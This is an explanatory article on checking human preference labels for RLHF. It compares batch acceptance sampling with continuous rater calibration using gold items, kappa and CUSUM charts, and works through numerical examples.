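# Continuous rater calibration and per-batch checks in human preference data

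## How human preference data is collected and checked

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters (or annotators or labelers), to compare the chatbots' answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better. Each record is called a preference label. Companies use many thousands of these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model learns to produce the kind of answer raters preferred.

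Raters make mistakes, interpret the same instructions differently, and may change their standards over time. A company that buys labels can inspect each batch and send back bad labels, or it can measure raters while they work and correct those whose ratings stray from the standard. It is not obvious which method improves the data more, or at what cost, partly because most projects use some of each.

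### From one comparison to a trained model

A rater reads two model answers to the same prompt, such as how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and marks a point on a scale to show which is better. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two common scales, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used in Anthropic's early work, that has no tie and so forces a choice. Developers usually reduce the rating to a pair, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", which discards most of the grading. The label records only that one answer was better than the other, and both may be wrong.

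The pairs go into a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 that turns comparisons into scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Raters take no part in this last step, so a consistent bias in their labels, such as a preference for longer answers, can pass into the language model uncorrected.

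The formula has no term for who made the choice or when, so it assumes that all raters share one set of scores and that those scores don't change. If three quarters of the raters prefer the five-step answer, the fit is the same as if a single rater picked it three times in four. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert objects that people's preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, and have more dimensions than one number can hold. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) likewise faults the usual preference model for leaving out raters' human factors and adds a separate model of their behavior. If a rater's standard changes in week four, the fit averages her old and new standards into the same scores, so quality control has to catch the change outside the formula.

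### Why labels arrive in batches

Companies mostly buy preference labels in batches rather than all at once, because the answers being compared should come from a recent version of the model in training. Models differ in how they write, and labels on answers from a closely related model teach the reward model about the differences it will later have to score. Lambert concedes that this need is thinly documented, but he cites supporting research and published practice, such as Meta's collection of data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Companies therefore work in a loop, generating answers, labeling them, training the model, and generating new answers from the improved version.

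Commercial schedules have the same effect. Vendors deliver weekly and plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a buyer who discovers in week two that the data would be more useful in week eight often cannot wait. Lambert describes a typical small contract as lasting six weeks and costing about $500,000. The first weeks go to calibration, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the late ones. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model. Sometimes it does not, and an inexperienced team spends the final weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. This is one practitioner's account, not a survey, and he warns that larger contracts vary considerably.

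"Calibration" in that account means that the buyer and vendor narrow down their goals and methods, which need not involve measuring individual raters. This distinction matters when comparing week one with week five, because the model should have changed by then, and the instructions and raters may have changed too.

The following figures are invented for a project of the same length. Twenty raters each judge 500 comparisons a week, which gives them a little under five minutes per comparison in a forty-hour week. They produce 10,000 labels in each weekly batch and 60,000 over six batches. A label costs 1 unit, and an expert check, in which a specialist reads the prompt and both answers and makes a new judgment, costs 3 units.

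### Inspecting labels and measuring raters

A batch check means inspecting a sample from a finished batch, then accepting, rejecting or repairing the batch. Continuous calibration means measuring raters against a reference throughout the work and responding to errors with feedback, retraining or removal.

| | Batch check | Continuous calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Object of inspection | Labels in one delivery | Individual raters |
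| Timing | After delivery, before training | While the work goes on |
| Response to a failure | Reject, relabel or repair the batch | Give feedback, retrain or remove the rater |
| Evidence from earlier checks | Each batch stands or falls on its own sample | Each rater's record accumulates |

In the invented project, the buyer might draw 200 labels from the third batch and pay experts 600 units to check them, which is 6% of what the batch cost. If the experts reject 50, the buyer has a fair estimate that a quarter of the batch is bad. But the sample averages only ten labels per rater, too few to identify with much confidence which raters are responsible. A manager who calibrates could instead include 25 comparisons with known answers in each rater's weekly 500. After three weeks, she would have 75 results on every rater and could tell one of them that he keeps choosing the longer answer.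 But she would not have directly checked the other 475 labels he produced that week.

The last row of the table is the least clear-cut in practice, because buyers remember a bad delivery. In *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) advise managers to adjust the amount of checking to past quality, with larger samples when errors run above expectation and smaller ones when they run below. They make an exception for anonymous crowd workers, whose turnover is so high that checking may have to stay at the same level throughout. The guide is based on a workshop of more than 30 project managers at Bloomberg, so it reflects experience rather than experiment. It covers data labeling in general, but this advice does not depend on the kind of label.

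Pipelines mix the two approaches, sometimes within one rule. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes how Meta and a vendor collected Community Alignment, an open dataset of about 233,000 comparisons from five countries. Every rater first completed ten training tasks. Of these, 9.4% were attention tests, comparisons in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. The project removed raters who failed two or more tests. It also sorted raters into queues of 500 and kept a whole queue in training until it had passed at least 85% of its tests. Auditors read raters' written reasons in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations, and at least 85% of those reasons had to be of medium or high quality. During the main collection, raters justified 28% of their labels, and auditors removed those who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in text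 or seemed to be using AI tools. The project removed more than 350 raters in total.

Removals apply to individual raters, while the queue threshold applies to 500 raters as a group, much as a batch check applies to a whole delivery. The queue threshold also rests on more evidence. If the 9.4% applied evenly, each rater saw about one attention test in training, while the raters in a queue saw about 470 in total.

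Other projects divide rater checks and batch checks differently. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a documentation framework for crowdsourced datasets, includes a worked example in which people rated how offensive tweets were. Each batch had 40 questions, including five checks, and the researchers dropped any batch with two or more wrong answers to the checks. The paper reports that this removed 12% of the data. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a language model scored the written explanation behind every label. Researchers then manually reviewed raters with many flagged explanations and deleted everything a confirmed poor rater had submitted. This method inspects labels but penalizes raters, and it can discard earlier work that may have been fine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which lists common sources of error in preference data, names both calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies for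 drift.

### Gold, repeat and anchor items

A gold item is a comparison with an agreed answer, which a manager adds to a rater's queue without telling the rater. Tseng and colleagues recommend that gold items make up at least 5% of the work, and more when raters are inexperienced. Raters should not be able to recognize them, and managers should keep adding new ones. The 25 gold items per rater in the invented project follow the 5% minimum.

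Attention tests are easy gold items. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt asks for an essay for a school science project. One response is an essay, and the others offer a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Passing shows that a rater was reading, but not that she can judge between two competent essays. A gold item that tested this skill would need an answer on which experts agree, and such answers are scarce. Both *How Humans Help LLMs* and *Users as Annotators* (2025) point out that preference work often has no true label.

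A repeat item avoids that difficulty because no one needs to know the right answer. The same rater sees the same comparison twice, ideally some days apart and with the positions of the two answers swapped, and the manager checks whether the rater picks the same answer again. The weakness is that a rater who always picks the longer text will pass every time.

Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from RLHF data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So large a shift would be surprising if those raters had only added random noise around the same opinions as everyone else. The researchers interpret the inconsistency as systematic and leaning in a particular direction.

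An anchor item is a fixed comparison that different raters label, or that raters label again in different batches, so that labels can be compared across people and weeks. Suppose the invented project gives raters the same 40 comparisons in weeks one and five, and the share of votes for the longer answer rises from 50% to 65%. The prompts and answers were identical, so unless the rise is due to chance, it must come from the raters or their instructions. Without anchors, the rise could also have come from an improving model. A gold item that all twenty raters see is also an anchor item.

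### Agreement and kappa

The simplest summary of two sets of labels is raw agreement, the share of items on which they match. Some matches happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between two raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. For example, suppose two raters label the same 100 comparisons "first answer" or "second answer". Both choose the first answer in 45 cases and the second in 30. Only rater one chooses the first in 15 cases, and only rater two does in 10. Their raw agreement is 75%. Rater one chooses the first answer 60 times and rater two 55 times, so two people choosing at random at those rates would agree in 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 51% of cases. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49.

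Kappa can change if the same labels are recorded by which model wrote the winning answer. Suppose both raters prefer the new model in 70 cases and the old one in 5, with the other 25 split 15 to 10 as before. Raw agreement is still 75%, but because the raters favor the new model 85% and 80% of the time, they would agree by chance in 71% of cases, and kappa falls to 0.14. A kappa from preference data therefore means little unless the reader knows how its author coded the choices. If the software shuffles the order of the answers and the author codes by position, chance agreement is near 50% and kappa is roughly 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement.

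With more than two raters, projects often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on much the same scale. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports 0.701 for its preference labels, partly because conditions were favorable. The raters were a small group of PhD students, each comparison came with a written criterion, and the project discarded the 15% of samples on which raters could not agree. A general question such as "which answer is more helpful?" would probably produce lower agreement. Neither statistic measures accuracy, since two raters who share a bias will agree very well.

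### What laboratories disclose

Developers publish very little about how they collect and check preference data for the models people use. Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats validation as a design choice, such as whether to check raters' labels against each other or against the designers' own gold labels. It finds that the reasons technical reports give for such choices are often partial, implicit or missing.

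*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average overall score fell to about 41 points from 58 the year before. On data acquisition the average was 31%, with Google and Meta at 33%, Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. The data acquisition indicators cover matters such as sources, instructions, pay and labor protections, but none covers how a company measures its raters, so a developer could score 100% on them without publishing an error rate.

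Community Alignment is the clearest recent exception because it reports its thresholds, sample sizes and removals. But the dataset is a research release, and its instructions told raters to follow their own opinions rather than an external standard, so the checks could test care and effort but not correctness. Zhang and colleagues collected the data in two waves, in April–May and September–October 2025, but their account of the checks includes no estimate of label error or measure of whether raters' standards changed. Evidence on how raters behave over weeks and months comes mostly from exam marking and crowdsourcing, and the theory of accepting or rejecting whole batches comes mostly from industrial inspection.

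## The case for checking each batch

Companies buy preference labels in batches and train reward models on them, so advocates of batch checks argue that the batch itself needs a guarantee. A wrong label has the same effect on the reward model whether it came from a tired rater, a vague instruction or software that swapped the two answers. An expert who reviews the finished labels can catch any of these errors, including those on kinds of prompts that no gold item covers. Because the review happens before training, a bad batch leads to a delay and some relabeling rather than a faulty model.

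Working in batches also gives managers fixed points at which to correct the guidelines or retrain raters. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of papers that introduced text datasets, recommends labeling one batch, evaluating it, and making any necessary corrections before starting the next. If the guidelines change only between batches, everyone knows which labels follow which version. Of the 314 surveyed papers that used human labeling or validation, only 68 (22%) reported such a cycle.

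Between checks, raters also judge without anyone correcting them. A manager who corrects raters every few days against her own gold answers may teach them to reproduce her taste. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible example, in a dataset whose labels NVIDIA bought from two vendors. The averaged ratings clustered around "better" on the general, science and coding prompts, which went to Scale AI, and around a tie on the multilingual prompts, which went to a vendor named Translated. The researchers suspect that Scale AI trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give strong judgments. But they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality, so the vendor's influence remains a guess.

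Batch checks also influence raters to some extent. If a buyer keeps returning a vendor's batches, the vendor will learn what the buyer dislikes and tell its raters. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on industrial inspection, describes this pressure on suppliers as a benefit. For preference labels the benefit is mixed, because the pressure moves raters toward the buyer's judgments even when those reflect only firm personal taste.

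### What a sample can guarantee

Acceptance sampling is an industrial method for deciding from a sample whether to take a whole delivery. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to labeled data. An inspector draws n labels at random from a batch and marks each correct or incorrect. The buyer accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than c errors. The inspector must be able to recognize an error, which is not always possible with preferences.

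Before choosing n and c, the buyer settles four numbers:

- the acceptable error rate, p_a, at which she wants to accept the batch;
- the unacceptable error rate, p_r, at which she wants to reject it;
- the producer's risk, α, the chance that she rejects a batch whose error rate is p_a;
- the consumer's risk, β, the chance that she accepts a batch whose error rate is p_r.

Typical values for either risk run from 1% to 20%, according to NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The plan then has to satisfy two conditions:

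P(at most c errors in the sample, if the batch has rate p_a) ≥ 1 − α

P(at most c errors in the sample, if the batch has rate p_r) ≤ β

Between p_a and p_r lies what statisticians call the indifference zone, where the buyer can live with either verdict.

The probabilities come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a finite batch without putting anything back. If D of the N labels are wrong, the chance of acceptance is

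P(accept) = Σ C(D, i) · C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i = 0 to c

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When the sample is less than about a tenth of the batch, the simpler binomial formula gives almost the same answer. Klie and colleagues warn against using it for batches of around 1,000, where a strict plan can take 40% of the labels.

The search for the smallest plan starts with c = 0, where c is the number of errors allowed in the sample. It compares the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk within β with the largest that keeps the producer's risk within α. If the first is no bigger than the second, the first is the sample size to use. If not, the search raises c by one and repeats the comparison.

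Suppose the buyer in the invented project wants to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 5%, with a 5% risk of a wrong decision in each case. Her batches hold 10,000 labels, so the binomial formula is accurate enough. If she allows no errors in the sample (c = 0), a batch with 5% errors passes with probability 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59 (0.95^59 = 0.048). But a batch with 1% errors passes with probability only 0.99^59 = 0.55, so she would reject 45% of such batches. To keep that risk under 5%, she could sample at most five labels, and then 77% of batches with 5% errors would pass. No plan with c = 0 therefore meets both conditions. The next table continues the search with larger values of c, using for each the smallest sample that keeps the chance of accepting a batch with 5% errors at or below 5%.

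| Errors allowed (c) | Labels sampled (n) | Chance of rejecting a batch with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 7% |
| 4 | 181 | 4% |

Every row gives the buyer the same protection against the 5% batch, even the row that lets her accept a batch after finding four errors. With the extra 122 checks, good batches rarely fail by chance. The sample of 181 is under 2% of the batch, and it would hardly grow if the batch were ten times larger.

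Projects often inspect a fixed percentage of each batch instead. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), whose annotators judge video evidence, inspects a random 20% of each batch and has a different annotator relabel the whole batch if more than 10% of the inspected labels are wrong. This check is less reliable for small batches. In a batch of 100, the inspector checks 20 labels, and a batch with 20% errors would pass about 18% of the time. A batch of 1,000 with the same error rate would almost never pass.

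The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad batch is accepted, which is easily confused with the chance that an accepted batch is bad. If half of all batches had 5% errors and half had 1%, the zero-error plan would accept about 5% of the bad batches, but about 8% of the batches it accepted would be bad, because it would also reject many good ones.

A buyer who repairs what she rejects can get a stronger guarantee. Under what *Attribute Sampling Plans* calls rectification, inspectors go through every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. The average share of errors that leaves inspection is then

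average outgoing error rate = P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N

where p is the error rate of incoming batches. The outgoing rate is low when p is low, because there are few errors to let through, and low again when p is high, because almost every batch goes to full inspection. For the 181-label plan it peaks at about 1.4%, when incoming batches have about 2% errors. So the buyer could promise her training team a long-run average of no more than 1.4% errors, whatever the vendor sends. If the vendor regularly sent 5%, though, she would be inspecting about 9,500 of every 10,000 labels.

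### Checking fewer labels

A buyer can often decide on a batch without checking a full sample by using a double plan, which draws a small first sample and takes a second only if the first is inconclusive. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares single and double plans on a batch of 1,000. A single plan that checks 134 items and allows up to three errors accepts 96.6% of batches with 1% errors and 7.8% of batches with 5%. The double plan checks 88 items first, accepting the batch if there is at most one error and rejecting it if there are four or more. If there are two or three, it checks another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples together contain no more than four errors. Compared with the single plan, the double plan has almost the same consumer's risk and a slightly lower producer's risk, and it needs only about 106 checks on average for a batch with 1% errors.

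In a sequential plan, the inspector checks one label at a time and stops as soon as the running count of errors is clearly low or clearly high. If the true error rate lies in the indifference zone, the count may never become clear either way, so Klie and colleagues recommend curtailment, which means stopping after as many labels as the single-sample plan requires and applying that plan's error limit.

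They compared these plans to the more familiar method of estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. They assumed batches of 1,000 and used a strict and a relaxed setting. The strict setting had a p_a of 1%, p_r of 3%, α of 1% and β of 10%, and the confidence interval had to be accurate to within one percentage point. The relaxed setting had a p_a of 2%, p_r of 5%, α of 5% and β of 20%, with a margin of two points. Confidence intervals almost always needed the most checks, roughly twice as many as curtailed sequential sampling. The reduction of "up to 50%" in their abstract therefore applies to the most efficient plan. In their simulations on two published datasets, a single sample saved less, and sometimes nothing. The datasets were CoNLL 2003, which marks names in news text and has errors in 6.4% of its sentences, and IMDB, which labels film reviews as positive or negative and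 has an error rate of 2.0%.

| Dataset and setting | Confidence interval | Single sample | Curtailed sequential (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 803 | 585 | 92 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 288 | 278 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 992 | 682 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 260 | 305 | 155 |

The confidence intervals in the table are for the version that needs fewer checks, which assumes in advance that the data is good. Sequential sampling saves the most checks on CoNLL 2003, where the error rate is so far above the limit that the inspector can stop early. On IMDB in the strict setting, where the true error rate is between 1% and 3%, the inspector needs 462 checks on average and the verdicts are inconclusive. The simulations used datasets whose errors were already known, and Klie and colleagues say the methods still need to be tested in live projects.

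The drawback of this saving is that acceptance sampling shows only whether a batch passes, without giving a usable error rate. A buyer who wants to know whether week four was worse than week three still needs to estimate that rate, and small samples give imprecise estimates. For a batch of 1,000 labels with a true error rate of 5%, Klie and colleagues put the margin of error at about four percentage points either way when 100 labels are checked, and still 2.75 points when 200 are checked.

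### Heavy filtering in the HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series gives the fullest published account of quality control after labeling. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters scored single answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three raters scored each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Scale AI, again the vendor, then subjected every annotation to automated checks and at least two human reviews. It removed the work of raters it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. Together, Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

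Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 and finally to 0.791. The weighting counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. These kappas measure how closely raters matched each other on single answers, not how often they were right or whether they agreed on which of two answers is better.

The two increases also have different causes. The increase to 0.706 came after the researchers clarified the guidelines on difficult cases, the vendor removed raters, and the project kept only the three closest scores out of as many as five. Clarifying guidelines mid-project can change how people judge, so it is closer to calibration than to a batch check, but the paper gives no separate figure for its effect. The final increase, to 0.791, came entirely from dropping the roughly 10% of samples on which the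 remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points.

Selecting raters who agree raises kappa by construction. If five raters each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three must choose the same one, so a project that keeps the three most similar votes will report perfect agreement on labels that contain no information. A finer scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), which collects judgments about how long everyday events last, discards the worker in each batch whom a statistical model rates least competent, recomputes Krippendorff's alpha, and repeats until alpha reaches 0.6. Every batch therefore ends with "substantial" agreement, however low its agreement was at the start.

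The cleanest measurement of the effect comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a companion dataset that compares the same pairs of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The raw weighted kappa was 0.489, and filtering raised it without changing any labels. Keeping only the three closest labels for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart, raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878.

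A higher kappa obtained in this way may still indicate better training data, since careless labels probably disagree with careful ones. There is some evidence for this from RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8%, compared with 66.1% for the same model trained on the original HelpSteer, where a single rater scored each answer. But HelpSteer2 also used different prompts, and its answers came from stronger models, so filtering can account for only some unknown part of the gain.

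Filtering by agreement cannot remove a bias that raters share. In the filtered comparisons, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers, or that raters favored whatever they read last. If raters did favor what they read last, the filter did not remove that bias. Filtering can also discard real differences of opinion. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* advises managers to find out why raters disagree before filtering, and to improve the guidelines rather than delete hard cases.

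*HelpSteer3-Preference* used much the same filter on a larger scale, with more than 6,400 raters and 40,476 comparisons in the released data. Each comparison had three to five raters. The project removed any comparison in which a rater marked both answers as invalid, kept the three closest labels for each of the rest, and dropped the comparison if those labels were more than two points apart. The kappa after filtering was 0.890. The researchers reasonably credit strict recruitment and the removal of weak raters as well as the filter, but we can't tell how much each contributed from a kappa measured after filtering.

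### One bad rater in a large batch

A guarantee about a batch covers only its average error rate, so a batch can pass even when one of its raters is bad. Suppose all twenty raters in the invented project normally get 5% of their labels wrong. The buyer cannot use the 181-label plan, because it would reject nearly every normal batch, so she samples 200 labels and accepts up to 15 errors. This plan passes 96% of batches with a 5% error rate and 14% of batches with a 10% error rate.

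If one rater starts guessing, half of his labels will be wrong, and the batch's error rate will be (19 × 5% + 50%) / 20, or about 7.3%. The buyer will accept that batch about 62% of the time, including his 250 or so wrong labels. If she rejects it, she sends back 9,500 ordinary labels from the other raters along with his 500.

The same guarantee for each rater would take about twenty times as many checks. The 59-label test would need 1,180 checks a week, and the 181-label plan would need 3,620, more than a third of the batch. Slightly fewer would be enough, because each rater's 500 labels are a small lot. Sequential plans make it harder to judge each rater, since an inspector who stops after 92 labels has seen, on average, fewer than five from each.

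Industrial inspection avoids the problem partly through how it defines a lot. *MIL-R-48233A(MI)*, a US military specification, requires an inspection lot to be essentially homogeneous and made by one manufacturer in one unchanged process, and a sample represents only the lot it came from. By that standard, a week of labels from twenty people looks more like twenty lots than one.

Klie and colleagues note a related limitation. Their method assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every label, but errors may depend on the annotator. How much this matters depends on how the inspector draws the sample. If she picks each label at random from the whole batch, the formula holds however the errors cluster, because it uses only the total number of errors. If she instead reads 50 labels from each of four raters, she still has 200 labels, but there is a four-in-five chance that none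 of them are the guesser's. The formula would then greatly overstate what the sample can show about the batch.

A defender of batch checks can answer most of this by stratifying the sample, drawing ten labels at random from each rater instead of 200 from the whole batch. The number of checks stays the same, and the standard error of the estimate for the whole batch falls slightly, from 1.8 points to 1.7. More usefully, the buyer can look at each rater's ten labels separately. If she investigates anyone with four or more errors, she has an 83% chance of catching the guesser in his first week and about a 2% chance of wrongly suspecting at least one of the other nineteen. She can then have his 500 labels redone and keep the rest, whereas the unstratified plan only let her judge all 10,000 together.

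Checking ten labels will catch a rater who has stopped trying, but usually not one who has merely become less accurate. If a rater's error rate triples from 5% to 15%, the same rule catches him in about 5% of weeks. Batch inspection does have a standard way to use earlier results. Under the military sampling standard, as NIST describes it, the buyer moves to a tighter plan when there is evidence that a supplier's quality has slipped, but this applies to the supplier as a whole. To catch the rater at 15%, the buyer would have to add up his individual results from week to week, and she would then be measuring raters as well as batches. Even then, she would have only 30 of his labels after three weeks. A rule that flags a rater at six or more errors, strict enough to spare most of the others, would catch him only 29% of the time.

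## The case for calibrating raters continuously

Advocates of continuous calibration think buyers should measure their raters from the start. They argue that most bad labels come from raters whose judgment has changed because they are tired, have misread the revised guidelines, or have started picking whichever answer is longer. These raters will keep making the same mistakes unless someone tells them, so rejecting their labels discards the work without fixing the cause.

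Suppose one of the twenty raters in the invented project slips from 90% accuracy to 80%, while the others stay at 90%. The batch's error rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%, although his error rate has doubled. One week of 25 gold items gives only weak evidence of the change, since he would miss about five instead of two or three, and a rater with 90% accuracy sometimes misses five too. After three weeks he would have missed about 15 instead of seven or eight, which rarely happens by chance.

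The earlier a manager notices a rater's mistakes, the fewer labels the rater spoils. Feedback may also improve the rater's next 500 labels, which rejecting bad labels cannot do. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tried five ways of getting crowd workers to mark faces in images more accurately, and only regular feedback on gold items helped (*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, 2021).

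### From gold items to an alarm

In continuous calibration, the manager updates a running statistic for each rater after every gold item the rater answers. When the statistic passes a limit, she finds out what went wrong, then gives the rater feedback or retrains, pauses or removes him. Some versions also tie pay to the result. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a company that estimates each rater's quality from gold items and sets pay accordingly.

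A plain average of all past answers makes a poor running statistic, because ten good weeks can hide a bad one. An exponentially weighted average gives recent answers more weight:

z_t = λ · x_t + (1 − λ) · z_(t−1)

Here x_t is 1 if the rater missed gold item t and 0 if he got it right, and λ sets how fast old answers fade. With λ = 0.05, an answer loses half its weight after about 14 more items. A rater whose average stands at 10% moves to 14.5% after a mistake and to 9.5% after a correct answer. The average therefore moves around even when the rater does not change, with a standard deviation of

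√( λ / (2 − λ) · p · (1 − p) )

where p is his true error rate. For p = 10% this is 4.8 percentage points, so a limit three standard deviations above normal would be about 24%. A rater who slipped to 20% would settle below that limit and cross it only through bad luck. A smaller λ brings the limit down to where it could catch him, but the average then takes longer to climb.

A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") is better suited to a small, lasting change. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and it is based on a likelihood ratio, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains. After each gold item, the manager compares how probable the answer would be from a rater who has slipped with how probable it would be from one who hasn't. She adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, which she never lets fall below zero:

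S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + w_t)

w_t = ln(p₁ / p₀) after a mistake, or ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) after a correct answer

The normal error rate is p₀, and p₁ is the error rate to detect. For a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, p₀ is 0.1 and p₁ is 0.2, so a mistake adds 0.69 to the score and a correct answer subtracts 0.12. Six correct answers cancel one mistake. The score can't fall below zero, so a rater's good weeks don't delay an alarm if their accuracy later drops.

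Suppose the manager sets the alarm limit at 3. Starting from zero, a rater triggers an alarm with five mistakes in eight gold items, six in 15 or seven in 22. Two standard approximations give the average waiting times for a limit h:

items until a real slip triggers an alarm ≈ (h + e^(−h) − 1) / D₁

items between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D₀

D₁ is the average rise in the total per item once the rater has slipped, here 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044. D₀ is the average fall per item, ignoring the floor, while he is still at 90%, here 0.037. With h = 3, the first formula gives 46 items, or a little under two weeks, and the second gives about 440. The twenty raters together answer 500 gold items a week, so the manager should expect roughly one false alarm a week.

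These formulas assume that the total stops exactly at 3, but the last mistake usually carries it past 3. Calculating the averages from every possible path of the total gives 53 items until a real alarm and about 630 between false ones. So detection takes slightly more than two weeks, and the manager gets about four false alarms every five weeks. The CUSUM is slightly better than flagging anyone who misses six or more of the week's 25 gold items. That rule takes about 65 items on average to catch the same slip and raises about two false alarms every three weeks.

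The settings matter more than the choice of chart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common defaults for another form of CUSUM, which subtracts a fixed allowance at each step. The allowance is half a standard deviation and the limit is four standard deviations. These defaults fail for right-or-wrong answers, though they may work for measurements on a continuous scale. A rater with a normal error rate of 10% would set off an alarm by making two mistakes within three items, and the manager would face about eight false alarms a week.

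Choosing the wrong p₁ also causes problems. In *CGR-CUSUM*, a paper on monitoring the quality of medical care, Gomon (2022) warns that badly chosen parameters can produce both false alarms and long delays. If the rater's accuracy falls only to 85%, the chart designed for a fall to 80% takes about 120 gold items to signal, or nearly five of the project's six weeks.

Even a prompt alarm prevents only a modest number of wrong labels in a project this short. By the time the rater at 80% has answered 53 gold items, he has also labeled about 1,000 ordinary comparisons, around 100 of them wrongly because of the slip. If he slipped at the end of week two and nobody noticed, the slip would cause about 190 wrong labels by week six, so the alarm prevents about 90 out of 60,000. The case for continuous calibration is stronger when a project runs for months or when several raters slip at once. If all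 twenty slip together, perhaps after a confusing change to the guidelines, one chart of their pooled gold answers will also reach the limit after 53 items, which takes the group about half a day.

### After the alarm

The manager should first look at which gold items the rater missed. If the shorter answer was better in most of them, he needs feedback on how he weighs length. If he misses only coding prompts, she can move him to other work. If other raters miss the same items, the gold answer or the guideline may be at fault. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, allowed for faulty test questions in a project where crowd workers picked the better of two arguments. At least a fifth of each worker's judgments were on hidden test questions, and workers could contest any question they thought was wrong. The researchers disabled the questions that proved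 unfit.

A CUSUM also shows roughly when the rater slipped, because the total usually starts climbing from zero soon afterward. The manager can have his labels redone from that point and keep the earlier ones, which corrects most of the 100 or so wrong labels he produced before the alarm. Once she has dealt with the cause, she resets the total to zero and starts monitoring again.

### Inspecting a continuous stream

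Industrial inspectors had a related method before CUSUM charts existed. In 1943, H. F. Dodge published a plan for goods that come off a conveyor belt one at a time, with no natural batches. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) summarizes his rules. The inspector examines every item until i items in a row are free of defects, then examines only a fraction f. As soon as he finds a defect, he goes back to examining every item until another i in a row are free of defects.

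An expert could check each rater's preference labels in this way as they come in. The next table assumes that the expert requires a clean run of ten labels (i = 10), then samples one label in ten (f = 0.1), and corrects every mistake they find.

| Rater's error rate | Share of labels checked | Error rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 24% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 51% | 9.8% |
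| 50% | 99% | 0.4% |

The plan directs more expert checks to the weakest raters without anyone having to identify them first. But even an ordinary rater, with a 10% error rate, would need about 120 expert checks a week. Dodge designed the plan for production with few defects, whereas experts disagree with even good raters on many preference labels. If the plan required a longer run of labels without errors, such as 30, a rater with a 20% error rate would almost never leave full inspection.

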